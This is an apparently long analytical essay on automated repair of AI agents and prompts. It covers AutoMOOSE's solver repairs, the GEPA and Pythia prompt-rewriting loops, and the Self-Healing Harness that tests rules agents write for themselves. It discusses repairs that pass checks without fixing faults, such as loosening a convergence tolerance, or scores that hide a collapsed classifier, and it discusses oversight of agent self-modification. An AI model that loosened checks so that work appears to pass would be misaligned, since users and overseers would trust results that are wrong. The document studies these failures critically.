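*AutoMOOSE* (Manna, Chan and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) describes a system that pairs failures with setting changes in advance. Its agents turn a plain-language request into a simulation in MOOSE, an established program for simulating materials. The main example is copper, which is made of small crystals called grains. When copper is hot, some grains grow and others vanish. MOOSE divides the metal into a mesh of cells and time into steps, and solves a set of equations at each step.

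AutoMOOSE's repair prompt contains five classes of failure. The settings it changes belong to the simulator, not to the language model.

| Failure | Repair in the prompt | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Time step too large | Halve the largest allowed step and allow 20 solver iterations | Usually improves it |
| Mesh too coarse | Use 1.5 times as many cells in each direction | Usually improves it |
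| Solver fails to converge | Change the tolerance from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ | Lowers it |
| Invalid numbers in the results | Check that two material constants are positive | None until someone corrects the constants |
| Parallel processes block each other | Use a single process | None |

If the failure is unknown or the model rates its confidence in a diagnosis below 0.7, the prompt requires the user's confirmation before any change.

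The convergence rule differs from the others because it changes the standard that a solution has to meet. The solver starts from a guess and improves it repeatedly. After each attempt it computes the residual R, which measures how far the equations are from balancing. With a relative tolerance ε, it stops at attempt k when

‖R_k‖ / ‖R_0‖ < ε

where R_0 is the residual of the first guess. Suppose that residual is 50. A tolerance of 10⁻⁸ requires the solver to get below 0.0000005, and a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ requires only 0.00005. If the solver gets stuck at 0.00002, it fails under the strict tolerance and succeeds under the loose one. The repair has not improved the solution. The solver may even stop earlier, at a rougher solution than the one it had just rejected.

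The prompt's wording is confusing because it describes the change from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ as a reduction of the tolerance, although 10⁻⁶ is a hundred times larger. A model that followed the wording instead of the numbers would make the test stricter.

#### When a looser tolerance is legitimate

Loosening the tolerance is reasonable when the extra error is small compared with the simulation's other errors. For linear equations, the relative error in the solution can be up to κ times the relative residual, where κ, the condition number, measures how sensitive the solution is to small disturbances. The solver solves a linear approximation of the equations at each attempt, so this bound is a rough guide.

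Suppose the mesh already causes an error of about 1%. If κ is 100, the looser tolerance raises the possible solver error from 0.0001% to 0.01%, which hardly matters. If κ is 100,000, it raises the possible error from 0.1% to 10%, and the solver may become the largest source of error. The error can also build up, because each time step starts from the result of the one before, and one of the copper simulations took 602 steps.

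A program could test this before accepting the change. It could take a stretch of the simulation that converges under both tolerances, run it once with each, and compare the quantity the user wants, such as the number of remaining grains. If the results agree closely, the looser tolerance is probably safe for similar stretches, but the stretch that failed may be harder than the one tested.

#### When it masks a bad mesh or model

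The solver may be failing because the mesh is too coarse to represent the material. Manna and colleagues require at least four cells across the boundary between two grains. In their worked example the boundary is 14 nanometres wide, so cells should be at most 3.5 nanometres long. The starting mesh has 96 cells along 1,000 nanometres, or about 10.4 nanometres per cell. The simulator can split cells near the boundaries as it runs, which may be enough to meet the requirement. If the mesh is still too coarse, loosening the tolerance lets the run finish but removes the error message that would have led someone to refine the mesh.

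The model of the material can also be wrong. Manna and colleagues found an example when they tested AutoMOOSE on 25 tasks. It wrote a valid input file for every task, but only 19 of the simulations ran and 15 passed every check. They traced the failures to two defects in the part of the program that writes the input files. For one type of simulation, it inserted placeholder constants instead of the properties of copper. For three-dimensional simulations, it reused time steps that suited two dimensions but were too large for the harder problem.

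The oversized time steps were a tuning fault, and a smaller first step was part of the fix. But no solver setting could have fixed the placeholder constants. If a looser tolerance had let one of those runs finish, the user would have received a plausible-looking simulation of the wrong material instead of copper. Manna and colleagues corrected both defects at their source and confirmed the corrections by rerunning the simulations.

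#### Which repairs AutoMOOSE actually made

None of the repairs that Manna and colleagues describe used the tolerance rule. In an early version of the paper, they claimed that the system had resolved three classes of "convergence failures" without human help, but all three were mistakes in the input file: an object declared twice, a parameter set twice, and a parameter that the installed version of MOOSE didn't recognise. Each time, MOOSE stopped with an error message identifying the problem, and removing the offending line fixed it. None of these failures fits the five classes in the repair prompt, and in the paper's later version, Manna and colleagues call them input-level defects.

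That version also adds a recovery module, which halves the time step after a solver breakdown and runs the simulation again. Halving the step takes more computing time, but it is a more conservative repair than loosening the tolerance because the solver still has to meet the original tolerance. Manna and colleagues tested the module's classifier on real logs and confirmed that it does not flag completed runs as breakdowns. They leave large-scale testing of the full cycle on real breakdowns to future work.

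#### What the checks can detect

The recovery module accepts a repaired run only if it finishes and passes the "Skeptic", a set of physical tests. For grain growth, the run must start with the requested number of grains, the number must never rise, and the simulation must reach its planned end. The number of grains N must also follow

1/N(t) − 1/N₀ = k·t

where N₀ is the starting number, t is time and k is the rate of growth. The fit must have an R² of at least 0.90 (1 would be a perfect fit). Finally, across several runs, ln k must fall on a straight line when plotted against 1/T, where T is the temperature. The slope of that line gives the activation energy, which indicates how strongly heat speeds up the growth.

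These tests would catch many bad simulations, but they can miss a steady bias. If a loose tolerance makes every rate 20% too high, 1/N still rises in a straight line. Since ln(1.2k) = ln 1.2 + ln k, the temperature line moves up without changing its slope, so the activation energy comes out right and the simulation passes every test even though its rates are wrong.

Comparing the rates with those from human-written input files would catch this, given enough runs. In single runs with 15 grains, AutoMOOSE and the human-written simulations agreed to within 0.5% at 450 kelvin but differed by more than 20% at higher temperatures, which Manna and colleagues attribute to different random starting arrangements. Differences that large could mask a 20% bias. With 200 starting grains, the average rates from 40 AutoMOOSE runs at each temperature and five human-written ones agreed to within 5%.

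A run can also fail a test for reasons other than a bad setting. The single run at 450 kelvin had an R² of 0.749, below the required 0.90, but the human-written run had 0.750. Only two of the 15 grains had vanished in each run, so there was little data to fit a line to. Halving the time step would not have helped, but a longer simulation or more grains might have.

### Selecting the luckiest setting

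An agent's results vary from run to run, so a setting can score best in a trial by chance, without fixing the fault. Manna and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write input files for eight tasks without the rest of AutoMOOSE, and repeated the test three times. It produced five valid files on average, but the results ranged from three to seven. If each run had used a different temperature, the one used in the run with seven valid files would have seemed best, even if temperature had no effect.

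Suppose a program tries 20 settings on 25 tasks each, and every setting has a true success rate of 60%. The standard error of each observed rate is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 25) ≈ 0.098

or 9.8 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent results lies, on average, about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, so the best setting will score about 60 + 1.87 × 9.8 ≈ 78%. The program will report an improvement of 18 points although all the settings are equally good. There is a 45% chance that at least one of them scores 80% or more.

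More tasks shrink the error slowly:

| Tasks per setting | Standard error | Expected best score | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.8 points | 78% | 500 |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 69% | 2,000 |
| 400 | 2.4 points | 65% | 8,000 |

Testing on fresh tasks exposes the mistake with less work. The program runs the winning setting and the original on 100 tasks that were not used in the selection. The winner's earlier luck doesn't affect its results on these tasks, so its expected score is 60% again, and about 95% of the time it will score between 50% and 70%. Even a second set of 25 tasks is useful, because the winner has only about a 7% chance of scoring 76% or better again. But each fresh set can be used for only one such test. If the program rejects the winner, tries the runner-up on the same tasks and continues until a setting passes, it is selecting for luck again.

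Noise can also hide a better setting. If one of the 20 has a true rate of 70% and the others stay at 60%, the better one scores highest less than a quarter of the time. Smaller gains are even harder to detect. A program would need nearly 1,500 tasks for each of two settings to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 65% at the usual 5% significance level.

These figures assume that every run succeeds or fails independently at the same rate. If all the settings face the same 25 tasks, and some are easy or too hard for every setting, the scores will differ less and the winner's score will be less inflated. The comparison also becomes more precise, since the program can compare two settings on the tasks where their results differ. It may still choose a setting that works well on those 25 tasks but on few others.

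Diagnosis helps here because it reduces the number of candidates, as it did for DARC. With three equally good settings instead of 20, the expected best score falls from 78% to about 68%. The same is true of a program that searches for a better prompt, where the number of candidates is practically unlimited.

### A changed default in Claude Code

On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium because the model sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the interface seemed to have frozen. Employees, not a repair program, made the change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the company's account of what followed. Users had speculated that Anthropic was saving computing power, which the company denied to Axios (*Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, 2026).

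In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort made the model slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. The company added notices and a more visible effort selector, but most users kept the default. On 7 April it changed the default back to high effort, and it set the default higher still for the newer Opus 4.7.

The repair addressed the delays but worsened performance on other work, and an average can make that loss look small. Suppose nine tasks in ten are easy and their success rate falls from 90% to 89%, while the success rate on the hard tenth falls from 60% to 45%. The overall rate drops by 2.4 points, from 87% to 84.6%, but people who mostly bring hard tasks see failures on those tasks rise from 40% to 55%. An automatic tuner set to favor speed and given Anthropic's test results would probably have made the same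 choice.

Two other changes made the cause harder to find. On 26 March, Anthropic released an update meant to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past code reviews and automated tests, and the company fixed it on 10 April. If a program had restored high effort on 1 April to test whether the complaints stopped, the bug would have kept some of them coming, and the program might have ruled out the effort setting as a cause.

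The remaining change was a prompt instruction to keep answers short, which Anthropic added on 16 April after several weeks of tests had shown no regression. One evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic now plans longer trial periods, broader tests and gradual releases for any change that might make the model less capable. A gradual release can serve the same purpose as testing on fresh tasks, because some users get the new value while others keep the old one, and neither group's tasks influenced the choice. But this works only if the loss in capability can be detected, and in March Anthropic at first had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

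## Rewriting a prompt in a loop: the symptom-detection experiment

Anthropic's employees wrote the instruction to keep answers short and later removed it. A program can also write and remove instructions, and can do so many times. It can't try every possible prompt, so most systems use the agent's mistakes to decide what to write next.

Take the shop's support agent, whose prompt tells it to refund "the full amount paid". One round of rewriting goes as follows:

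1. The program runs the agent on, say, 40 old complaints for which it has the correct refunds.
2. It collects the runs that ended in a wrong refund.
3. A language model reads those runs and explains each mistake, for example that the agent counted the delivery charge as part of the amount paid.
4. The model turns its explanations into a revised prompt, which might tell the agent to refund the price of the goods without delivery.
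5. The program runs the agent with the revised prompt and scores the results.
6. It keeps the revision if the score has risen, discards it otherwise, and starts the next round.

The third step is a diagnosis, but the program never checks it directly. It only checks whether the resulting prompt scores better, so the choice of complaints in step 5 matters a lot. If they are the same 40, a prompt that lists the 40 correct refunds will get a perfect score and be useless for the next customer.

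### How GEPA chooses what to rewrite

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), short for Genetic-Pareto, describes a version of this loop that serves as a baseline for several later optimisers. It can handle systems with several prompts, such as one for writing a search query and another for composing the answer.

GEPA keeps a pool of candidates, which at first contains only the original system. It splits its examples into two sets, one for finding errors and one for comparing candidates. In each round, it picks a candidate and one of that candidate's prompts, then runs the candidate on a small random batch from the first set. A language model then reads the prompt, the record of each run (including reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs), the scores, and any text the evaluator produced, such as a compiler's error message. The model writes a revised prompt, which GEPA tests on the same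 batch. If the score doesn't improve, GEPA discards the revision. Otherwise, it runs the new candidate on the whole second set and adds it to the pool. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the second set.

The obvious way to pick a candidate for the next round is to take the one with the best average so far. Agrawal and colleagues found that this tends to get stuck, because the program keeps polishing one strategy. GEPA uses a Pareto rule instead, comparing candidates task by task. Suppose three candidates have tried four tasks:

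| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every task and better on one. A has the best or tied-best score on three tasks and B on two, so GEPA picks A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. A rule based on averages would never build on B, although B is the only candidate that solves task 4.

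With the rest of the method unchanged, the Pareto rule raised the average score on four benchmarks by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always picking the best candidate.

The main test covered six benchmarks, including competition maths, instruction following and questions that require several documents. MIPROv2 is an earlier prompt optimiser, and "merging" combines prompts from different branches of GEPA's search.

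| Average score | Original prompts | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 45.2% | 47.8% | 54.9% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.0% | 58.7% | 65.2% | 66.4% |

On Qwen3 8B, GEPA also beat GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. GRPO reached 48.9% after 24,000 scored runs per benchmark, while GEPA used 3,936 on average.

GEPA with merging lowered Qwen3 8B's score on IFBench, the instruction-following benchmark, from 36.9% to 28.2%, a regression that the averages obscure. This was probably not a fluke, because *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) reran the method and found a drop from 38.6% to 29.1%.

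### Independent tests of GEPA

Chen tested how much of an optimiser's gain comes from analysing errors and how much from trying many prompts and keeping the best. The control method gives a language model a few random examples of the task, asks it to write a prompt, scores the prompt on 15 to 50 validation tasks, and repeats, without analysing any mistakes. On GPT-4.1 mini it matched GEPA's average of 61.1% over the same six benchmarks, with 55% fewer scored runs. GEPA did better on some tasks that need more reasoning, leading by six points on HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several documents), while the control did better on others. The comparison used a single random seed and unequal budgets, so the tie is approximate. Still, it suggests that on many tasks the diagnosis in step 3 adds little to trial and selection.

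*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tested GEPA on two newer models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On 250 competition maths problems, GEPA raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen. With the new prompt, Qwen solved 22 problems it had missed with the old one, but missed three it had solved before.

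Much of DeepSeek's improvement came from changes in how it formatted its answers. The new prompt told the model to write only the final answer in a box, give exact values instead of decimals, and write multiple-choice answers in the format the checker expected. This is a repair if another program reads the answers, but it doesn't make the model better at maths.

On HotpotQA, GEPA helped neither model. With Qwen, it found no prompt better than the one-line prompt it started with, so it returned that one. Agrawal and colleagues had reported a rise from 38% to 69% on this benchmark with GPT-4.1 mini, but their system had to search for the documents, so GEPA could improve the instructions for writing queries. Giummarra and colleagues gave the model ten paragraphs that already contained the answer, which left GEPA less to improve.

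GEPA's results may depend heavily on the starting prompt, judging by two papers that propose rival methods. In *ESPO* (2026), GEPA started from a deliberately misleading prompt and raised the average score over seven datasets from 31.1% to 70.9%. In *MAGE* (2026), the starting prompt scored 62.4% and GEPA's replacement scored only 34.0% on the test. The tasks also differed, but a rewrite can lower the score further when the starting prompt already works.

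### Pythia and the three symptoms

*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) reports, round by round, how a rewriting loop made its own prompts worse. Most of the researchers work at Massachusetts General Hospital (MGH), where they used an open-source program called Pythia to decide whether a doctor's note shows that the patient has a particular symptom.

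Clinicians had labelled 400 notes, one per patient, for shortness of breath, chest pain and "brain fog", the memory and concentration problems that can follow Covid. The experiment used 200 notes for development and held back the other 200 for validation. Every step used Llama 3.1 70B at temperature 0. The starting prompt contained only the name of the symptom, and Pythia ran for seven iterations per symptom.

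Pythia measures a prompt in three ways. Sensitivity is the share of positive notes it finds, and specificity is the share of negative notes it correctly leaves alone. With TP for positives found, FP for false alarms and FN for positives missed,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

which is 1 for a perfect prompt and 0 for one that finds no positives.

In each iteration, Pythia runs the current prompt on all 200 development notes and stops if both sensitivity and specificity have reached their targets. Otherwise it works on the one that falls short, or on sensitivity if both do. To raise sensitivity, one agent explains why each note was missed and another adds detection patterns to the prompt. To raise specificity, a different pair of agents explains the false alarms and adds exclusions.

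As a safeguard, Pythia goes back to the previous prompt when F1 on the development notes falls, but it then rewrites that prompt again, with the failed one attached as a bad example. Every iteration therefore ends in a new, untested prompt.

| Symptom | Share of notes | Positives in 200 notes | Effect of one note on sensitivity | F1, iteration 1 | F1, iteration 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | about 6 | 16.7 points | 0.25 | 0.09 |
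| Chest pain | 12% | about 24 | 4.2 points | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | about 46 | 2.2 points | 0.75 | 0.41 |

These three F1 scores, measured on the validation notes, all fell. For brain fog, sensitivity swung between 1.0 and 0.0. At iterations 3 and 6, the prompt detected none of the positive notes, yet its accuracy was between 95% and 97%.

### How 95% accuracy can hide a collapse

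Accuracy is the share of records that a prompt classifies correctly. When a symptom is rare, nearly all records are negative. If 30 of 1,000 records are positive, a prompt that misses all 30 and raises 20 false alarms still classifies 950 of the 970 negatives correctly, so its accuracy is 95%.

| Prompt | Positives found | False alarms | Accuracy | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds none, raises some alarms | 0 of 30 | 20 | 95% | 0% | 0 |
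| Answers "no" every time | 0 of 30 | 0 | 97% | 0% | 0 |
| Finds all, raises more alarms | 30 of 30 | 50 | 95% | 100% | 0.55 |

Accuracy doesn't distinguish the first prompt from the third, and it ranks the second above both. A repair program that kept the most accurate prompt would end up with one that always answers "no".

MGH's post about the experiment, *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), attributes the collapse to a system "chasing better performance metrics". That is misleading if it means accuracy, because Pythia revises its prompts using sensitivity, specificity and F1. Sensitivity and F1 are zero when a prompt finds nothing. Accuracy didn't cause the failure, though it would have hidden the failure from someone reading a summary.

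The score can also penalize some mistakes more than others. *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (2026) uses GEPA to screen research literature, with a score that penalizes false positives and false negatives differently. It recommends afterwards reporting ordinary measures on held-out records, such as precision (the share of flagged records that are truly positive) and recall (another name for sensitivity).

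### Why a rare symptom makes the loop swing

About six of the notes are positive, so the agent that explains missed cases has at most about six to examine. A prompt that has become too broad can wrongly flag dozens of the other 194.

If it flags 60, the summarising agent may receive 60 reasons for leaving a note out, such as forgetfulness after a sleeping pill, confusion during a fever or poor concentration in a patient with depression. It turns these into exclusions. But patients with brain fog may also take sleeping pills or be depressed, so a few exclusions can rule out all six positive notes. In the next iteration, the six missed notes dominate the feedback, the prompt becomes broad again, and the cycle repeats.

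The agent that explains false alarms doesn't look at the notes the prompt classified correctly, so it can't check which of them a new exclusion will remove. For this kind of problem, *Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization* (2026) proposes showing the model nearby successes together with the failures, so that it can look for the boundary between them.

Few positives also make it harder to judge a finished prompt. A prompt that finds 30% of brain fog cases on average would miss all six in a sample about 12% of the time (0.7^6), so some of the apparent collapses could just be poor prompts. Six development notes may also use quite different phrases from six validation notes, so a rule that fits the first group perfectly may find nothing in the second.

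In Cagan and colleagues' results, F1 fell 45% for shortness of breath, the most common symptom, and 17% for chest pain. These scores don't support their claim that the damage was inversely proportional to how common the symptom was. The F1 for shortness of breath was still 0.76 at iteration 6, so nearly all of its loss came in the last rewrite, even though about 46 notes were positive for it.

A small change in wording can do a lot of harm when examples are plentiful. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to look for damaging prompts. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to a maths prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's success rate from 76% to 10%. The prompt still contained the task and the required answer format, but the model mostly copied the answer placeholder instead of filling it in.

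### Guiding the loop or selecting afterwards

Cagan and colleagues tried two remedies. A guiding agent checked the results after each iteration and told Pythia to try a different direction when they failed to improve. A selector agent picked the prompt with the highest F1 on the development notes after all seven iterations had finished.

| Symptom | Guided, development F1 | Guided, validation F1 | Selected, validation F1 | Best iteration, validation F1 |
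|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.44 (iteration 2) |
| Chest pain | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.72 (iteration 1) |
| Shortness of breath | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 (iteration 6) |

For brain fog, guidance produced a prompt that seemed the best so far on the development notes but found no positives among the validation notes. Cagan and colleagues conclude that guidance worsened overfitting, with prompts fitted to the development notes instead of the symptom. The selector avoided this failure, and they recommend selecting a prompt after the loop ends rather than intervening while it runs.

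The brain fog result is striking, but the two remedies tied for shortness of breath. The tables also omit development scores for the unguided prompts, which would show how large the gap was without guidance. According to MGH's post, the oscillations intensified under guidance, but the paper reports that they shrank on the development notes.

The selector picked iteration 1 for all three symptoms, so the remedy amounted to discarding the six later iterations. The description doesn't make clear whether iteration 1 used the bare name of the symptom or the first revision. If it used the bare name, the rewriting loop contributed nothing to the chosen prompts.

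Selection also protects only against failures that show up in the scores it uses. According to Cagan and colleagues, the guided brain fog prompt had the highest development F1. A selector comparing that prompt with the unguided ones on development F1 would have chosen it, even though its validation score was zero.

Cagan and colleagues say the selector does better because guidance gives the system more ways to overfit, while the selector chooses among prompts that Pythia wrote without access to the selection criterion. The second reason is not quite right, since the safeguard in the basic loop already uses development F1 to decide which prompt to rewrite.

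Pythia's use of the same 200 notes to find errors and to choose the winning prompt may matter more. GEPA uses separate examples for the two steps, which guards against prompts that merely fit the errors they came from. Splitting Pythia's development notes in two would leave about three brain fog cases in each half, so it would need more data first. If 3% of notes are positive, getting 50 positive notes would take about 1,670 notes, unless clinicians deliberately searched for positive ones.

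### The comparison with expert word lists

For each symptom, Cagan and colleagues also built a list of clinical terms from the medical literature and flagged every note that contained any of them. They compared these lists with the selected prompts on the validation notes.

| Symptom | Word list F1 | Selected prompt F1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 0.058 | 0.25 | +331% |
| Chest pain | 0.67 | 0.72 | +7% |
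| Shortness of breath | 0.79 | 0.75 | −5% |

The 331% is large because the baseline is nearly worthless. The brain fog list flagged all 200 notes. Only six were positive, so flagging every note gives an F1 of 12/206, or 0.058. A single term that occurs in every note, perhaps in a standard heading, could have caused this, and deleting it might have made the list a much stronger baseline.

The prompt's score isn't high either. An F1 of 0.25 could mean that it found one of the six notes and raised one false alarm, or that it found all six and raised 36. In the first case, finding one more note would raise F1 to 0.44, the score of the "best" iteration. The chest pain and shortness of breath lists are more informative baselines. The prompt scored slightly higher than one and slightly lower than the other, with the practical advantage that nobody had to compile a list.

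### Evidence from other tasks

In its post, MGH calls the instability "a property of autonomous optimization under certain conditions" and extends the warning to finance and critical infrastructure. The experiment covered one model from 2024, one hospital system and three symptoms. It doesn't show how often the same swings would appear with another model or a different split of the notes.

The broader finding, that a rewriting loop can make a system worse while its own scores improve, holds in two other cases, neither of which involved a rare class of examples. Giummarra and colleagues also tested SkillOpt, which edits a document of advice for the model and accepts an edit only if it improves the score on a separate set of tasks. On HotpotQA with Qwen, that score rose by 15.6 points, but the score on new questions fell by 3.2. With DeepSeek, SkillOpt accepted only one edit, which raised the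 score on the separate set by 0.8 points but lowered the score on new questions by 6.2. The edit added an instruction to include qualifying phrases in answers, and the longer answers matched the expected ones less closely.

*p1* (2026) offers an explanation for tasks with varied examples, such as maths problems. A prompt that helps with one problem may harm another, so candidate prompts have nearly equal average scores and the optimiser has little basis for choosing between them. When a task is more uniform, a good instruction tends to help with most examples.

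The advice to select among prompt rewrites instead of guiding them has mixed support. Chen's control, which only selects, did about as well as GEPA on average, but GEPA's analysis of errors did better on HotpotQA and some maths tasks. GEPA also combines the two approaches, using explanations to guide each rewrite and a separate set of examples to choose among the candidates.

Choosing the best prompt after the loop ends also requires testing the prompts where bad ones can do no harm. Pythia ran its seven prompts on stored notes, and no patient's care depended on the answers. If a refund agent rewrote its prompt while serving customers, it would already have paid out wrong refunds by the time the selector rejected the bad prompts.

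## Rules an agent writes for itself: local fixes, regressions and accumulation

An agent already in use usually adds one rule at a time instead of replacing its whole prompt. Suppose the shop's support agent refunds a delivery charge by mistake. It writes itself a rule, "Never refund delivery charges", and handles the next ordinary return correctly. But if the shop does refund delivery when it has sent the wrong item, the agent now gets those returns wrong, although it used to get them right. This is a collateral regression, in which a rule fixes the failure that prompted it but breaks something that used to work.

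Counting how often the old error recurs would not reveal this. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) reports that none of the errors its rules addressed recurred in 11 working sessions. That is encouraging, but the delivery rule would do equally well on this measure. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested rules for both effects, and their results allow a rough estimate of how often a local fix does damage elsewhere.

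### How the Self-Healing Harness tests a rule

The Self-Healing Harness is software that wraps around an existing agent. After every turn, the agent waits while the software scores what it has just done. Two scores between 0 and 1 run all the time, one for progress on the task and one for coherence. A low score alone triggers nothing, because a long task is mostly unfinished for most of its length. The software reacts to either of two patterns:

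- The score stalls, meaning that it has gone 10 turns without a gain of at least 0.02 and its best value is still below 0.5.
- The score drops more than 0.15 below its best value.

The software leaves an agent alone if its progress score climbs slowly from 0.1 to 0.3. If the score stays at 0.3 for ten turns, the software scores the agent's latest turn on whether it used the right tools and the right arguments. If either of those scores is also too low, the software saves the session as a failure case for later tests. Whether or not it saves the session, it posts a notice about the stalled progress in a workspace outside the conversation.

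The agent can then open the notice, look at the flagged turn and write a rule to prevent the problem. Active rules average 348 characters, or roughly 60 words. The agent's context holds only an index of the rule files, so it has to open a file to read the rules. The agent can't edit the scores or the test that decides whether a rule stays.

A new rule takes effect provisionally. To test it, the software replays up to three saved sessions with the same kind of failure and up to two "protected" ones, with the rule in force. For each session s and metric j, it computes

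Δ_j(s) = score in the replay − score in the original session

The software keeps the rule if the metric it targets rises by at least 0.05 in at least one failed session and no metric falls by 0.05 or more in any replayed session. For example, the delivery rule might raise task completion from 0.4 to 0.8 on an ordinary return but lower it from 0.9 to 0.5 on a wrong-item return. The software would reject the rule despite the gain, provided one of the two protected sessions involved a wrong item.

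The software saves only sessions in which something failed, and it protects the metrics on which those sessions scored well. The test therefore excludes sessions that went smoothly throughout.

### How many fixes caused damage

Tayebati and colleagues ran four models on four sets of tasks, each time with and without the software, which makes 16 pairs. The tasks came from AppWorld, Terminal-Bench and the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, of which the software kept 1,244 and retired 1,062.

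| Outcome | Rules |
|---|---|
| Kept after replay | 420 |
| Rejected after replay: improved the triggering failure but damaged protected behaviour | 211 |
| Rejected after replay: did not improve the triggering failure | 172 |
| Decided without a conclusive replay | 1,503 |

The 211 rules account for 55% of the 383 rejections that replay decided. A more useful comparison is with the 631 rules that improved the failure that triggered them. A system that tested only for that improvement would have kept all 631, though a third of them had a measured regression. Some regressions were large, including a fall of 0.60 in task completion.

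However, some of these regressions may be noise. The software compares a replay with the original session, and an agent can do worse the second time even without a new rule. A test with five sessions and four metrics makes 20 comparisons. If each score had a 3% chance of falling by 0.05 at random, a harmless rule would fail about 46% of the time. Selecting cases by their original scores also adds bias. Metrics protected because they scored well will on average score a little lower on a second attempt, and metrics selected as failures will score a little higher. These shifts make a rule that does nothing look like a local fix with a side effect. Replaying the same sessions without the rule would measure these effects, but the software doesn't do this, and Tayebati and colleagues did not check whether a second replay would lead to the same verdict.

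The count could also be too low, because two protected sessions are a small sample. If a rule damages one session in 20, a random sample of two will contain no damaged session about 90% of the time. A sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

The software never tested many of the rules for regressions. When replay isn't possible, it watches the next three sessions and keeps the rule if the failure stops or its rate falls by at least five percentage points. If it has no earlier record, it assumes that the failure used to occur in every session, so one clean session in three is enough. In that case, if the failure actually occurs in half of all sessions, a useless rule would pass with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. On Terminal-Bench, where a replay would mean rebuilding the whole task environment, the software kept all 70 rules that the agents proposed.

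Tayebati and colleagues attribute the 1,503 verdicts without a conclusive replay to these forward trials, but this seems inconsistent with their log of validation events. Of those verdicts, 1,433 came from outside Terminal-Bench, where the log lists only 439 forward trials. In the airline tasks, a mix-up between two ways of counting turns also ended many replays before the agent reached the behaviour in question.

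### Whether the agents did better

The agents' average task score was higher with the software in all 16 pairs, but usually only slightly. On AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 0.701 to 0.723, with a 95% interval for the gain of 0.006 to 0.040. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 0.032 on the retail tasks. In the other 14 pairs, the interval includes zero. The largest gain, 0.146 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Terminal-Bench, was measured on ten tasks and has an interval from −0.28 to +0.52.

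All 16 pairs showed a gain, which would be very unlikely by chance if the pairs were independent. They are not quite independent, because the models faced the same tasks and every run used the same random seed. The software probably helps a little, but the comparison can't show which part helps. Agents with the software also received notices that they were stuck, and took up to 1.8 more turns per attempt. In most of the runs with detailed records, the advantage appeared early, before many rules had built up, so the notices may explain some of it.

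Tayebati and colleagues designed, but did not run, an experiment in which the agent's rules take effect permanently without a prior test. They acknowledge that, without this experiment, their results don't establish the benefit of testing rules before keeping them. The experiment could not simply put the 211 rejected rules back, because an agent that keeps a bad rule meets different failures and writes different rules afterwards.

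The added expense and delay are clearer. Running the tasks cost $177 without the software and $211 with it. Writing and testing rules cost another $93, bringing the total to 1.72 times the original. Attempts also took much longer, mostly because the agent waits for its scores after each turn. The paper reports a slowdown of roughly 1.7 to 7 times, but its table includes one worse case, in which the average retail attempt went from 20 seconds to 175.

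The scores come partly from language models acting as judges, and an early version of these judges wrongly marked the agent down for calling tools to read its notices and rules. In a sample of the judges' explanations, 14% listed these calls as a fault. New instructions to the judges reduced this to 0.17%. An agent repairing itself from the earlier scores could have written a rule against using its own repair tools.

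### From 13 rules to 70

On AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna's advantage disappeared as its rules accumulated. GPT-5.6 Terra did the same tasks with fewer rules and did not decline steadily.

| Quarter of the run | Luna, advantage over the plain agent | Terra, advantage over the plain agent |
|---|---|---|
| First | +0.017 | +0.031 |
| Second | +0.009 | +0.001 |
| Third | +0.006 | +0.040 |
| Fourth | −0.016 | +0.018 |
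| Average active rules, first and last quarter | 13 and 70 | 10 and 47 |

Every rule had passed its own test, but over the same period the text Luna read per turn grew from 1.5 to 2.5 times what the plain agent read.

The decline has a p-value of about 0.02, but Tayebati and colleagues examined five runs in this way. If none of them had a real trend, the chance that at least one would look this bad is roughly 10%. The result is a warning sign, and a second run with another seed would provide much more evidence.

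It is easy to see how a set of approved rules could become harmful. As a hypothetical example, suppose each approved rule has an independent 2% chance of doing harm that the test missed. The chance of at least one harmful rule among n is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

which is 23% for 13 rules and 76% for 70. In practice the rules wouldn't be independent, since an agent that misunderstands a tool may write several bad rules about it.

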